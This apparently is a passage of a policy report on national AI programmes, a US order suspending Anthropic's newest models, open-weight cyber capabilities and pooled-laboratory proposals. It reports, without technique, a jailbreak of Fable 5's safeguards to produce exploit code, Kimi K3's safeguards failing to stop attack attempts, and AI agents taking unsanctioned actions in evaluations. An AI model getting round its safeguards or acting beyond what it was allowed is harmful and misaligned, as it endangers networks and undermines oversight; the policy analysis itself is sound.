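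| Seoul commitments, 2024 | A framework with limits on acceptable risk | Mistral, Cohere, Naver, Samsung, G42, Technology Innovation Institute | Voluntary |
| New Delhi commitments, 2026 | Findings on use, multilingual testing | Sarvam and BharatGen, among others | Voluntary |
| Institutes' network | Shared testing methods | None directly, since its members are public bodies | Advisory |

A Thai or Ukrainian team that adapts an open-weight model for use in its own country falls outside nearly all of this. No common standard yet applies to such a team, so it hasn't broken one.

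The United States, which has the least need of a national programme, has made the clearest recent retreat from the language of safety. The Trump administration renamed the American AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. In 2026 the institute's parent agency dropped "safety" from the name of its consortium of outside organisations, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*. The new names prove little by themselves, and the consortium still has a group on chemical and biological security. The centre also still tests dangerous capabilities, as its work on Kimi K3 showed.

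### Sponsoring and regulating the same developer

A government that pays for a model has reasons to go easy on it. Suppose that a safety test would cost the developer C and prevent harm worth H across the world. The test is worthwhile if H is greater than C. But a government may count only the fraction h of the harm that would fall on its own citizens, and it may give the developer's costs a weight w. It will then require the test only if

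hH > wC

For a country with no developer, w is close to zero, so it may demand tests that cost more than they are worth. For a sponsor, w is 1 or more. If h is 1 percent and w is 1, a sponsor would require a $10 million test only if it prevented more than $1 billion of harm worldwide. In this illustrative example, the conflict arises without any corruption. It is most serious for dangers that cross borders, such as an open-weight model that helps people attack computer networks.

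France is the best-known case. In November 2023, late in the negotiations over the AI Act, France, Germany and Italy circulated a paper that opposed binding rules for general-purpose base models and proposed codes of conduct instead. The French developer Mistral had lobbied for lighter rules, and one of its advisers and shareholders was Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs. Germany also had a developer, Aleph Alpha. But Italy had no company of comparable standing, so the wish to protect a national developer cannot be the whole explanation. Some officials also believed that the law should regulate uses of AI rather than the models themselves.

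The attempt failed in its main aim. The final Act kept binding duties on models, but limited the heaviest to those with systemic risk and exempted open models from some paperwork. France could not grant itself an exception because it had to agree the law with 26 other member states and the European Parliament. The Act also gives supervision of models to the Commission, so the French government does not supervise the models of Mistral, which it backs.

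Frazier sees the Paris summit of February 2025 as part of the same trend. He argues that earlier summits in Britain and South Korea had concentrated on safety and shared rules, whereas President Macron courted investors with promises to "simplify" EU regulation. Later events only partly support this reading. The EU postponed its rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as those built into regulated products, to December 2027 and August 2028. But the duties on general-purpose models, which matter most to Mistral, became enforceable in August 2026. A summit's agenda is also weak evidence about regulation, since any host may use the event to promote a local company.

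South Korea is a harder test because its science ministry both runs the national competition and administers the Framework Act. From 2027 the state will also own part of the frontier project. No Korean model in the competition is known to come near the Act's threshold of 10²⁶ operations, so for now the Act's strictest duties would fall mainly on foreign companies. That could be favouritism or a sensible focus on the most powerful models. The frontier project should help to show which. If it trains a model above the threshold and the ministry then raises the threshold or delays enforcement, critics who allege favouritism will have a strong case.

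Signs elsewhere are milder. A Canadian expert told the mapping's researchers that the government prefers sector-by-sector rules because it prioritises commercialisation. Britain has an option to invest in Cosine and imposes no binding duties on providers of general-purpose models. It has no such duties to relax, so any conflict would show in a reluctance to introduce them.

The mapping finds that Kenya, Nigeria, Brazil and Chile have drafted some of the most demanding duties, while several countries with stronger AI industries prefer voluntary methods. The formula above predicts this pattern. But none of the four bills has passed, and drafting a strict bill is easy. South Korea also breaks the pattern, with a strong industry and binding duties, and the mapping leaves the question open.

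Moving regulation to Brussels reduces the conflict but does not remove it. The EU is paying for OpenEuroLLM, and Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner who speaks on enforcement of the AI Act, is also responsible for technological sovereignty. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that she confirmed the first requests for information but did not say which companies had received them. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the Commission asks European developers the same questions as American ones. They could check if the Commission published the recipients and the questions.

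### Whether a developer at home brings expertise and a seat

Supporters argue that national programmes strengthen common standards by bringing in more governments with technical competence. A state with its own developer, they say, gains engineers who know how models work, a model that its testers can examine freely, and a place in the bodies that write the standards.

The point about access has some merit. Testers need a less restricted version of a model to see what it can really do, like the version of Large 4 that Mistral planned to give state authorities. Britain's institute depends on companies' goodwill for such access. A government could make it a condition of funding, which would give it a reliable supply of models on which to train its testers. South Korea could do this for every finalist in its competition.

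Expertise in testing does not seem to require a national model, though. Britain set up its institute in 2023, years before it backed Cosine, and the institute has since tested leading American and Chinese models. The EU's AI Office has hired METR to help it assess the danger of losing control of AI. Singapore built SEA-LION and publishes some of the most specific testing tools of any government in the mapping, including its AI Verify framework. Singapore may have learned from building the model, but the record contains no evidence that the tools depended on it.

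Membership of the institutes' network is a more direct test of whether a national model wins a country a seat. Kenya and Australia are members without a prominent national model, while the United Arab Emirates (Falcon), India (BharatGen) and Switzerland (Apertus) have national models but are not members. A national model is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a seat. The members all have a public body able to take part in testing, which a government can set up for much less than the cost of training a large model.

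Japan's influence also came mainly from diplomacy. During its G7 presidency in 2023, before Fugaku-LLM existed, it launched the Hiroshima Process, which produced the first international instrument to single out the most advanced AI systems. South Korea hosted the 2024 summit a year before its competition began. It already had capable companies, and Naver and Samsung were among the signatories, so domestic industry may have helped. That supports having some AI developers at home, but is weaker support for having the state choose and fund one.

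The value of a seat also depends on the powers of the body it belongs to. Bengio and colleagues note that most risk management remains voluntary, with only a few jurisdictions turning parts of it into law. Kenya can help write the network's guidance, but neither Kenya nor the network can make a developer follow it. For a middle power without a large market, access to the EU's findings could be more useful than another meeting, because the Commission can demand answers from developers that would ignore a request from Kenya.

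### Differing rules as experiments

Nobody yet knows which AI rules work best, so there is a case for letting governments try different ones. The mapping's conclusions are close to this view. It identifies several workable routes and argues that harmonisation may have more to build on if it starts from what each jurisdiction already has instead of waiting for the rules to align.

Governments could all learn from comparing the incident reports that their different approaches produce. The EU threatens fines for failing to report. India's guidelines propose a national database to which companies could report without threat of penalty, on the theory that they will then disclose more. Korean financial companies should report when they fear that an incident may occur, whereas the EU's Code lets providers judge whether a near miss is important enough to report.

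At present nobody could make that comparison. India's cyber agency expects some reports within six hours and Brazil's courts expect some within 72 hours, while many other provisions set no deadline. The provisions also count different events as incidents. No body in the dataset is responsible for collecting reports across developers, so a failure that appeared in five national models at once could look like five unrelated faults. Governments could keep their own penalties and deadlines and still agree on what an incident is and which facts a report must contain.

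Good rules would also have to spread from one country to another, and the mapping cites opposite views on whether they do. Christoph argues that AI developers can offer the same model everywhere and prepare the full safety documents only for European customers, so strict rules need not change practice elsewhere. Iradukunda replies that the Code's safety measures apply to the model itself, and that making a separate version for each market would cost too much. Both can be right, because a summary of training data affects only the paperwork, while training a model to refuse help with biological weapons changes how it behaves wherever it is offered.

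Experiments are safest when a government can correct its mistakes and its own citizens bear most of the consequences. For example, India can add penalties later if companies do not report. Experimenting with open-weight releases is riskier because no government can recall a dangerous model.

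## When access was cut off: the American order of June 2026

A government can cut off access to a model that runs only on its developer's servers. In June 2026, an order from the US Commerce Department led Anthropic to switch off its two newest models worldwide. The case tests D1, the premise that dependence on a few foreign developers is dangerous.

### From release to return

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to trusted partners in a cyber-defence programme, Project Glasswing. Computer Weekly's *US suspension of Anthropic models prompts AI sovereignty calls* reports that around 50 organisations had access to Mythos 5.

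Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with compute, bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (Stanciuc, 2026) also mentions a jailbreak that a well-known figure published on X on 10 June, but Anthropic traces the order to Amazon's report. An official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the administration had first tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release.

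The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter required the company to suspend access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign-national employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone.

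Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) explains the law behind the order. Under American export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. The department can also impose a licence requirement on a single company immediately by sending an "is informed" letter. It had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. An essay in the Harvard Law Review confirms that Anthropic's letter took this form, and the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes it as the first known use of these powers on a particular frontier model.

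It is unclear whether the rules cover a user abroad who sends a prompt and gets a reply. Export controls have not traditionally applied to foreign use of American software over the internet, and in January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend them to remote access. The order's legality was therefore open to dispute, but Anthropic complied the same evening.

On 26 June the department dropped the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of named organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) states that the organisations that regained access were American. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July.

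By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic says it blocks Amazon's technique in over 99 percent of cases. The classifier also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. Anthropic promised the American government early access to future models, prompt notice of serious jailbreaks and compute for testing. On 30 June it was still negotiating access to Mythos 5 for its international partners. A notice the next day announced that both models were back but did not mention those partners.

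### What users lost

Users went without Fable 5 for about 18 days, and most of them probably lost little. The model had been out for three days, and Anthropic's older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available throughout. Kohli (2026) writes in *The AI Kill Switch, And Why Sovereign AI Just Became Non-Negotiable* that a model on which businesses around the world had built their workflows disappeared overnight, but few businesses can rebuild their workflows in three days. For most of them, the order took away an upgrade. Anthropic said the model was "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", but that figure includes everyone who could use it, whether or not they relied on it.

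Network defenders had more to lose, because they used Mythos 5 for work that older models did less well. CEPA, a Washington think tank, argues that the order handicapped defenders, who use AI every day to find flaws, fix them and test the repairs. More than 80 cybersecurity leaders signed an open letter asking the government to lift the order. Nobody has published an estimate of how many flaws went unrepaired because of it.

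The order also covered Anthropic's foreign engineers. Rozenshtein notes that such a control could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) puts the foreign-born share of technical staff at the leading American laboratories at up to 70 percent. That figure overstates how many staff such a control would affect, because many foreign-born engineers have become American citizens.

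The exemption of 26 June supports D1 better than the initial shutdown does. The shutdown cut off American and foreign companies alike. But for at least four days after the exemption, some American organisations had Mythos 5 back while Anthropic's international partners were still waiting. Those partners had already been trusted with the model, so the delay had more to do with their location than with how they would use it.

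### Reactions and what followed

Politicians from opposing French parties, including Gabriel Attal and Jordan Bardella, called for AI sovereignty, as did Geert Wilders in the Netherlands, according to AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026). In the House of Lords, Baroness Kidron asked whether Britain's dependence on American companies in health, education and security had become a critical vulnerability. Baroness Lloyd, replying for the government, did not directly address national security but said that Britain would build strength in key parts of the value chain so that it could offer "technologies that no one else can do without". The aim is bargaining power, which a country can have without its own general-purpose model.

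Jagtiani, an analyst at the German Marshall Fund, proposed in Computer Weekly that European countries spread their dependence over more partners, including Canada, Japan, South Korea and India. Brookings' *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models* describes the order as strengthening existing ambitions, of which distrust of the United States was a leading cause.

Christakis argues in *The Anthropic episode* against reading the order as a deliberate "kill switch" aimed at Europe or any other ally. The facts support this, since the stated concern was a security flaw and Americans lost access too. The motive makes no immediate difference to a hospital whose AI service has stopped, but it helps in predicting how long a future order will last. A government worried about a flaw will usually restore access once the developer has repaired it, while a government using access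 as leverage in a trade dispute may hold out much longer.

Companies and cities offered alternatives within days. Graylin and Rosenwasser note that China's Z.ai released GLM-5.2, which anyone can download, on 13 June and promoted it as free of borders. Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen a day later. The Japanese company Sakana advertised its own release as having "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Graylin and Rosenwasser conclude that none of this was a coincidence. The timing and the slogans may well have been responses to the order, but training a large model takes longer than a few days, so the order cannot explain why the models existed.

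Usage figures are just as hard to interpret. On OpenRouter, a platform that directs requests to many models, Chinese open-weight models rose from less than 2 percent of traffic in late 2024 to about 61 percent of usage among the top models in 2026. Huang and Li report in *China Weighs Limits on the AI Models American Companies Love* that DeepSeek's share of AI usage on another platform, Vercel, rose from 1 percent in April to 23 percent in June. But DeepSeek had released a new model in April, and its share of spending stayed in the low single digits. Users could have switched because of low prices rather than fear of export controls.

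The order's effect on public funding is also uncertain. Britain gave Cosine computing time in April, two months before the order, and South Korea's competition was already a year old. The clearest official link came in August, when the South Korean vice-minister mentioned export controls while defending the case for a domestic model. South Korea's $3.5 billion frontier project followed in October, but only after the science minister had criticised the existing competition. The order probably strengthened the case for programmes already under way, but there is little evidence that it started a new one.

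### Whether a national model would have helped

A national model would have been useful in June only if it was available, better than whatever users still had, and quick to switch to. A simple formula combines these conditions:

benefit = max(0, T − s) × max(0, N − B)

T is the length of the cut-off in days, and s is the number of days it takes to switch. N is the daily value of the national model to the user, and B is the daily value of the best other model still available to them. If no national model exists, N is zero.

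Switzerland had Apertus and France had Mistral's models, but Britain's Lumen was still unfinished in October, so a British ministry could not have used it in June.

The second condition was the hardest to meet. Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 remained available, so B was high, and national models trained from scratch were far weaker. Anthropic promoted Fable 5 for demanding work such as software engineering and scientific research, where a weaker national model would have been a poor replacement even for Opus 4.8. A national model might have been better at a few tasks, such as writing in a small language, but users who cared about those tasks already had reason to prefer it before the order.

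The result would have been different if Washington had blocked every American model. B would have fallen to the value of a Chinese or European model, or to zero for a ministry that refuses to use Chinese models. A national model good enough to translate forms and summarise letters would have been worth a great deal to that ministry, but a company that used Fable 5 to rewrite large programs would still have been badly off.

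Switching time matters most in a short cut-off. A bank that needed two weeks to test a new model would have gained four days of use from it during the June cut-off. In a year-long cut-off, it would have gained 351 days. Users can cut switching time to almost nothing by designing their systems to work with several models, as an analyst at the consultancy Gartner recommended after the order. Some already do this to save money. DoorDash, an American delivery company, sends its hardest tasks to Fable and simpler ones to Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model. A ministry could keep a national model running alongside an American one, but it would have to pay for and keep testing both.

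### Other ways to secure access

Governments have cheaper ways to prepare for a cut-off than building a model.

| Option | Whether it would have worked in June 2026 | What could still end access |
|---|---|---|
| National model on domestic hardware | In some countries, for modest tasks | Little at first; a halt to chip exports would prevent successors |
| Second American supplier | Yes, GPT-5.5 stayed available | The same American officials |
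| Supplier in a third country | Yes, for tasks within the reach of Mistral's older models | That country's government |
| Open-weight model hosted at home | Yes, GLM-5.2 from 13 June | Nothing for copies already downloaded; the developer or its government for new versions |
| Negotiated guarantee | No; the first exemption went to American organisations | A decision in Washington to break it |

A second foreign supplier is usually the cheapest option, since it may require only another account and some testing, but its value depends on who can give it orders. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the American government also asked OpenAI to limit its newest model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners. Two American suppliers therefore protect a user against a technical failure or a price rise at one of them, but much less against an American order, for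 which they have a high β in the reliability formula.

A guarantee in a contract with Anthropic would have achieved nothing, because the company had to obey its government. The guarantee would have to come from the US government, for example as a standing licence for named hospitals and ministries in allied countries. The exemption of 26 June had roughly this form, so the department can evidently issue one. This is the only option that gives users the frontier model itself, but it is only as reliable as the relationship between the two governments.

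Britain did not get such a licence, even though its AI Security Institute had helped Anthropic test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. British users lost the model along with everyone else. To get a licence, a country would probably need to offer something the United States wants more urgently than technical cooperation, the kind of strength Baroness Lloyd described. Most countries with national programmes have nothing comparable to offer.

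### What an open-weight model offers

Moonshot's Kimi K3 is the best-documented test of the open-weight option. The company released the model on 16 July 2026 and later published its weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American study, shows how useful such a model can be and how little control anyone has over its use.

Kimi K3 can carry out long technical tasks without help. Its one complete attack on the simulated company network covered about 20 machines, work that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average it got six steps further than GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model for such work in June. On a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, Kimi K3 scored 32 percent and GLM-5.2 24 percent. A government that had downloaded GLM-5.2 in June could therefore, without asking the US government, have moved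 to a markedly stronger model within six weeks.

The American models were still well ahead, as the earlier comparison of training resources showed. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) says Kimi K3 can compete with the latest models from leading American laboratories. Both judgements may be right, since the institutes tested only cyber skills and a model can be closer to the frontier in ordinary office work. The institutes call their results preliminary. The way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests they could run, and their overall cyber score comes from a single benchmark. The simulated network also had no active defenders, so one success in ten attempts does not mean Kimi K3 could break into a well-protected company.

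More worryingly, the assessment found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks or writing attack code during the tests. Park (2026), in *Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities Are Real*, goes further and says the model has no safeguards against offensive use, but the tests do not establish this for every kind of request. A ministry that hosts Kimi K3 would have to build its own filters and monitoring, which Anthropic provides for users of Fable 5.

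Hosting the model is also demanding. At one byte per parameter, its 2.8 trillion parameters take up 2,800 gigabytes, which would fill 35 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and answering requests would take more memory. A government with a machine like Isambard-AI could easily host the model for its own officials, but serving a whole population would take many copies. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* notes that Moonshot published the model under a custom licence, whereas GLM-5.2 has the standard MIT licence, which permits almost any use. A government's lawyers would need to check Moonshot's terms before it built a public service on the model.

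### China can withhold models too

Many start-ups and some national programmes already depend on Chinese open-weight models. Chatham House cites an estimate from the investment firm A16Z that about 80 percent of start-ups using open models depend on Chinese ones. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that Singapore's national model is now built on Qwen, as is K2-Think from the United Arab Emirates. Chatham House argues that Britain should keep access to Chinese models even if the United States restricts them.

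In July 2026 China's Ministry of Commerce talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to Chinese AI models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). Huang and Li report that officials were considering a stricter pre-release review that might require developers to delay a model or keep it from foreign users.

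A formal proposal followed in October. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) describes draft export controls on 23 AI technologies. The thresholds include 10²⁶ training operations, two trillion parameters and a place among the top ten models on relevant leaderboards. Kimi K3 exceeds the parameter threshold, so its successors may need a licence if passing one threshold is enough. The ministry called the controls limited in scope and accepted comments until 15 November. *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (The Straits Times, 2026) interprets the draft as a sign that Beijing can stop the outflow of models, though it is not doing so now.

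The Chinese draft would do almost the reverse of the American order, which cut off remote use of models whose parameters never left Anthropic's servers. The draft would restrict the transfer of parameters but leave access through websites and apps alone. Foreign users could then keep using the newest Chinese models, but only as a service that the developer or the Chinese government could later switch off.

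Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* points out that withdrawing models already published would have no practical effect. But the best open-weight models already trail the best closed ones by about four months, so a user left with the last Chinese release would be about 16 months behind after a year if progress continued at the same pace. Someone using the model for routine work could find another supplier in that time, but the lag would be too long for anyone who has to defend a network against the newest attacks.

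American and Chinese restrictions are not fully independent. According to The Straits Times, concern about American models such as Mythos has led China to do more to protect its own. If growing cyber capabilities lead both governments to restrict their best models in the same year, a user with one supplier in each country could lose access to new models from both.

### How often access might be revoked

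The June order shows that the United States can revoke access to a model without warning, but a single order is very little evidence of how often it will do so. If such orders arrive at random at a constant rate, and this was the only one in the four years after ChatGPT's release, the 95 percent confidence interval for the rate runs from one order in about 160 years to 1.4 orders a year. A government could justify almost any level of spending by choosing a figure from that range.

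The assumption of a constant rate is also doubtful. Earlier models had weaker cyber skills, so officials had less reason to restrict them, and the request to OpenAI suggests that restrictions are becoming more common. But Rozenshtein notes that Washington wanted to settle the dispute quickly because a long ban could weaken confidence in American AI. Anthropic's later promises should also let officials raise concerns before a release. Both would make sudden withdrawals rarer, although foreign users might then wait longer for new models or never receive them.

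### The power to withdraw a dangerous model

The government justified the order on safety grounds. According to Rozenshtein's summary, David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or pull the model. If a widely available model could do that, leaving it online while the two sides argued would be reckless. A government can have such a model switched off within hours, which no one can do with Kimi K3.

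Anthropic disputes the facts. It says that less capable models, including Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration of how to exploit one. It adds that perfect resistance to jailbreaks does not appear possible, so applying this standard across the industry would halt new releases. The company tested its own product, though it reports that CAISI's researchers also judged the safeguards extraordinarily strong. A political quarrel makes the government's motives harder to judge, since the Pentagon had already blacklisted Anthropic and the defence secretary celebrated the order.

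Even Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe models, provided they follow a transparent process set out in law. The case for this power therefore depends on how much danger a withdrawal removes, not on whether officials used it well in June. The danger removed is roughly the difference between what attackers can do with the withdrawn model and what they can do with the best model still available. Having more independent suppliers reduces that difference, just as it reduces the harm to a hospital that loses access to a model.

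Suppose three countries each host an equally dangerous model, and each government would withdraw its own with a probability of 80 percent, independently of the others. All three models would be withdrawn in only 51 percent of cases, compared with 80 percent if there were a single supplier. If one of the three is open-weight, no combination of orders can remove the danger. This is a further drawback of the independence that supporters value in national programmes.

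CEPA argues that American controls do not deter attackers, because Chinese models have fewer guardrails, are beyond American control and will probably match Fable 5 within months. The Kimi K3 assessment supports the point about guardrails. It also shows that the best American models had attack skills in July that the best open-weight model lacked. Withdrawing such a model could give defenders several months to repair their systems, a temporary but worthwhile benefit.

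Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* warns that broad or unpredictable restrictions may push allies to build alternatives that weaken American control. Clearer rules could slow this. Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a system that scores jailbreaks by how much capability they add beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they enable, how easy they are to use and how easy they are to find. If governments adopted it, foreign users would have a better idea of what could trigger a withdrawal of access.

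Because a jailbreak is scored by what it adds to "existing tools", the same jailbreak scores lower each time a stronger open-weight model is released. A national developer could therefore make another country's withdrawal order look unjustified by publishing a near-frontier model, even though the total danger had grown.

A modest national model can keep everyday services running, so resilience and safety conflict much less over those services. For the most demanding work, a government has to choose between a hosted model that someone can switch off and a downloaded model that nobody can switch off.

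## Comparisons with other industries, and proposals to pool effort

Governments built their own versions of foreign technology long before AI. In some industries, they later agreed on common rules with the countries they had wanted to be independent of. Those cases are relevant to whether national AI models can coexist with common safety standards.

### Satellite navigation

Europe built its Galileo satellites for much the same reason many governments now fund national models. Until 2000 the United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate, and it kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that the possibility of being denied GPS was enough to make Europe fund Galileo, Russia revive GLONASS and China build BeiDou, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars. They think assurances about AI are even harder to believe, because the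 technology belongs to private companies with duties to shareholders and creditors as well as to their home government.

The European Union had spent about €10 billion on Galileo by December 2016, when the first services began eight years behind the original schedule. It had expected private investors to pay two thirds of the deployment costs, but negotiations with them collapsed in 2007 and taxpayers paid instead. The EU budgeted about €9 billion more for Galileo and a smaller companion system for 2021 to 2027.

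Europe and the United States negotiated to make Galileo compatible with GPS. The United States objected to a planned Galileo signal that overlapped with a new American military signal, because it could not have jammed Galileo's signal in a war without disrupting its own. Europe moved its signal. In 2004 the two sides agreed on a common civilian signal, and in 2007 they settled its detailed design. Ordinary phones now use both systems. When a fault took Galileo's services down for about a week in July 2019, receivers kept working using GPS.

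Galileo is good evidence that allies can duplicate a technology out of distrust and still make the two versions work together. The AI equivalent would be common definitions for reporting test results and a common software interface that let a ministry switch models quickly. But navigation is an easy case. Two working systems give the same position, and a receiver can check one against the other, whereas two language models may give different answers that are both defensible, or share the same mistake. Galileo's satellites are built to last more than a decade, while a national model falls behind within months. A second navigation system also adds little danger, so Galileo isn't evidence about whether having more AI developers makes a catastrophe more likely.

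### Civil aviation

Aviation is a better guide to safety. Airbus began in 1970 as a Franco-German programme to build an alternative to American airliners, and it became Boeing's equal while fatal accidents became much rarer. Each new aircraft type needs a certificate from its maker's home regulator: the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for Boeing and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) for Airbus. Under bilateral agreements, each regulator accepts much of the other's work and checks selected parts itself.

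Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people and strained this arrangement. Software that relied on a single sensor had repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down. The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees, and other countries had largely relied on the FAA's certification. China grounded the aircraft the day after the second crash, the EU a day later and the United States a day after that.

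EASA then reviewed the design itself and let the aircraft return in January 2021, two months after the FAA and with some conditions of its own. Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights with it until 2023. Mutual recognition survived, but authorities now defer to one another less. Newcomers do not get recognition automatically. China certified its C919 airliner in 2022, but EASA said in 2025 that its own assessment would take another three to six years.

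Common certification lets new makers compete without lowering the standard, but a mistake by one trusted authority then affects every country that relies on it. If the home authority misses 10 percent of serious flaws, a partial second check that catches half of those reduces the share that gets through to 5 percent. A second authority that repeats the first one's tests may catch none. AI security institutes could therefore save effort by accepting each other's results while still running a few tests of their own. AI developers carry out most safety testing themselves, much as Boeing took part in certifying its own aircraft.

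Aviation differs from AI most in enforcement. An airline cannot legally fly an uncertified aircraft, and an authority can ground a whole fleet in a day. Most AI security institutes can't stop a release, and no authority can recall an open-weight model. A plane crash is also obvious, and investigators usually recover the flight recorders, whereas a model that gives slightly worse medical advice in Thai may do harm for years before anyone notices.

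The grounding also shows the limits of having a second supplier. Airlines with Airbus aircraft kept flying, but Airbus's order book was full for years, so airlines that wanted replacements had to wait. Similarly, a national model is of little help to a neighbouring country that is cut off from its usual AI supplier unless the model's developer has spare compute.

### Nuclear power

Sharing information about a reactor fault was not enough to prevent the Chernobyl disaster, because nobody made the plants act on it. In 1983, tests at the Ignalina plant in Soviet Lithuania found that lowering the control rods into a reactor of the same type as Chernobyl's could briefly raise its power. The designers told other plants but had not changed the rods by April 1986, when the same effect contributed to the explosion at Chernobyl.

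Some nuclear operators and governments were already working together on safety before the Chernobyl accident in 1986. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American operators set up an institute to inspect their plants, and a group of Western countries began exchanging incident reports. Chernobyl made the effort worldwide. Within five months, governments had adopted a convention on early notice of accidents that might spread radiation across borders. In 1989, operators founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators, whose members review each other's plants in confidence. Governments adopted the Convention on Nuclear Safety in 1994.

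A Chatham House study cited in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* argues that AI will follow a similar course, with meaningful global coordination becoming feasible only after a cross-border crisis and only where existing institutions can support it. Three Mile Island is a partial counterexample, because an accident that killed nobody led American nuclear operators to cooperate.

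AI developers already have near misses to learn from. According to the same mapping, Britain's AI Security Institute recorded 19 cases in ten evaluation runs of AI agents taking unsanctioned action against real systems or people. But the incident-reporting rules would not cover many such warnings. The mapping cites a comparison of Californian and EU law by Gomez and colleagues, who found no duty to report near misses and no way to add up related incidents that are each too small to report. The discovery at Ignalina was also a near miss, because it harmed nobody at the time.

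Nuclear operators have less to lose than AI developers from disclosing safety problems. A Finnish power station does not compete with a Korean one for customers, so it can freely describe a faulty valve. A developer that describes a jailbreak may help its rivals and attackers. Developers could share the technical details in confidence with one another and with government testers, and publish only that an incident occurred and how serious it was.

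Peer review can also miss dangers. Before the Fukushima accident in 2011, the operators' association concentrated on how staff ran their plants and much less on whether the designs could survive extreme events. It widened its reviews afterwards. AI developers that review one another could likewise agree on a list of dangers that leaves one out.

### Proposals for joint laboratories

Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* lists four approaches: specialising in part of the supply chain, aligning with a superpower, sharing sovereignty with other countries, and hedging across several suppliers. A joint laboratory is the most ambitious form of shared sovereignty.

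Belfield proposes a pooled effort led by the United States, in a paper dated September 2024 and posted publicly in July 2025. Leicht, a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, describes one without the United States in *The Moonshot* (2026), an essay published days after the June order.

| | Belfield | Leicht |
|---|---|---|
| Members | The United States and allies such as Britain, the Netherlands, France, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Canada and Australia | The EU, Canada and Australia, with an open invitation to Britain, Japan and South Korea |
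| Money | No fixed budget; chips, data centres and power could cost hundreds of billions of dollars | About $500 billion over four years |
| Location of compute | The United States | Several member countries |
| Control | The US government decides and consults allies | A company's leaders run the work; each government appoints a "project czar" |
| Safety | Risk assessment; tests before, during and after training; security against foreign spies | Czars pass on governments' non-negotiable demands |

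Belfield compares a joint project with a purely private one and a purely national one. In his own judgement, the joint project is best for legitimacy, safety, avoiding a race, keeping the peace and preventing misuse, second to a national project on security, and the least feasible of the three. His strongest practical idea is to build in stages, as the physics laboratory CERN did with its accelerators. Members would first pay for a pilot model, then decide every year or two whether to fund a larger one. They would bring existing private developers into the project only if it went well, by giving the project priority in the supply of the most advanced chips.

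Allies that wanted protection against another June order would gain little from an American cluster under American control. They could leave, but most of what they had paid for would stay behind. Belfield mentions an option that would help, transferring each finished model's parameters to licensed organisations in the member countries. An ally could then keep running the model it had, even if Washington excluded it from the next one.

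Leicht's project would be legally independent but would rely on American hardware. He estimates that it needs about 3 million chips comparable to Nvidia's Blackwell and 5 to 6 gigawatts of power, at a cost of $275 to $300 billion. Woodward and Rogoyski put a one-gigawatt AI data centre at almost $40 billion, which implies $200 to $240 billion for the same power. Leicht's estimate is higher because he allows for the project's inexperience and a crowded chip market, and he warns that his numbers could be well off. A larger problem than cost is that the US government could refuse to let Nvidia, an American company, sell the chips.

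Leicht also expects Washington to tempt members away, for example by offering one of them data centres and an exemption from export controls. Adding members spreads the cost but makes a defection more likely. If each had an independent 10 percent chance of leaving within four years, the chance of losing at least one would be 27 percent with three members and 47 percent with six. To prevent this, he proposes that members commit most of their money, staff and infrastructure in a form they cannot take back. He doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would join reliably. Belfield has a similar doubt about a joint project without the United States, because the East Asian allies depend on American defence.

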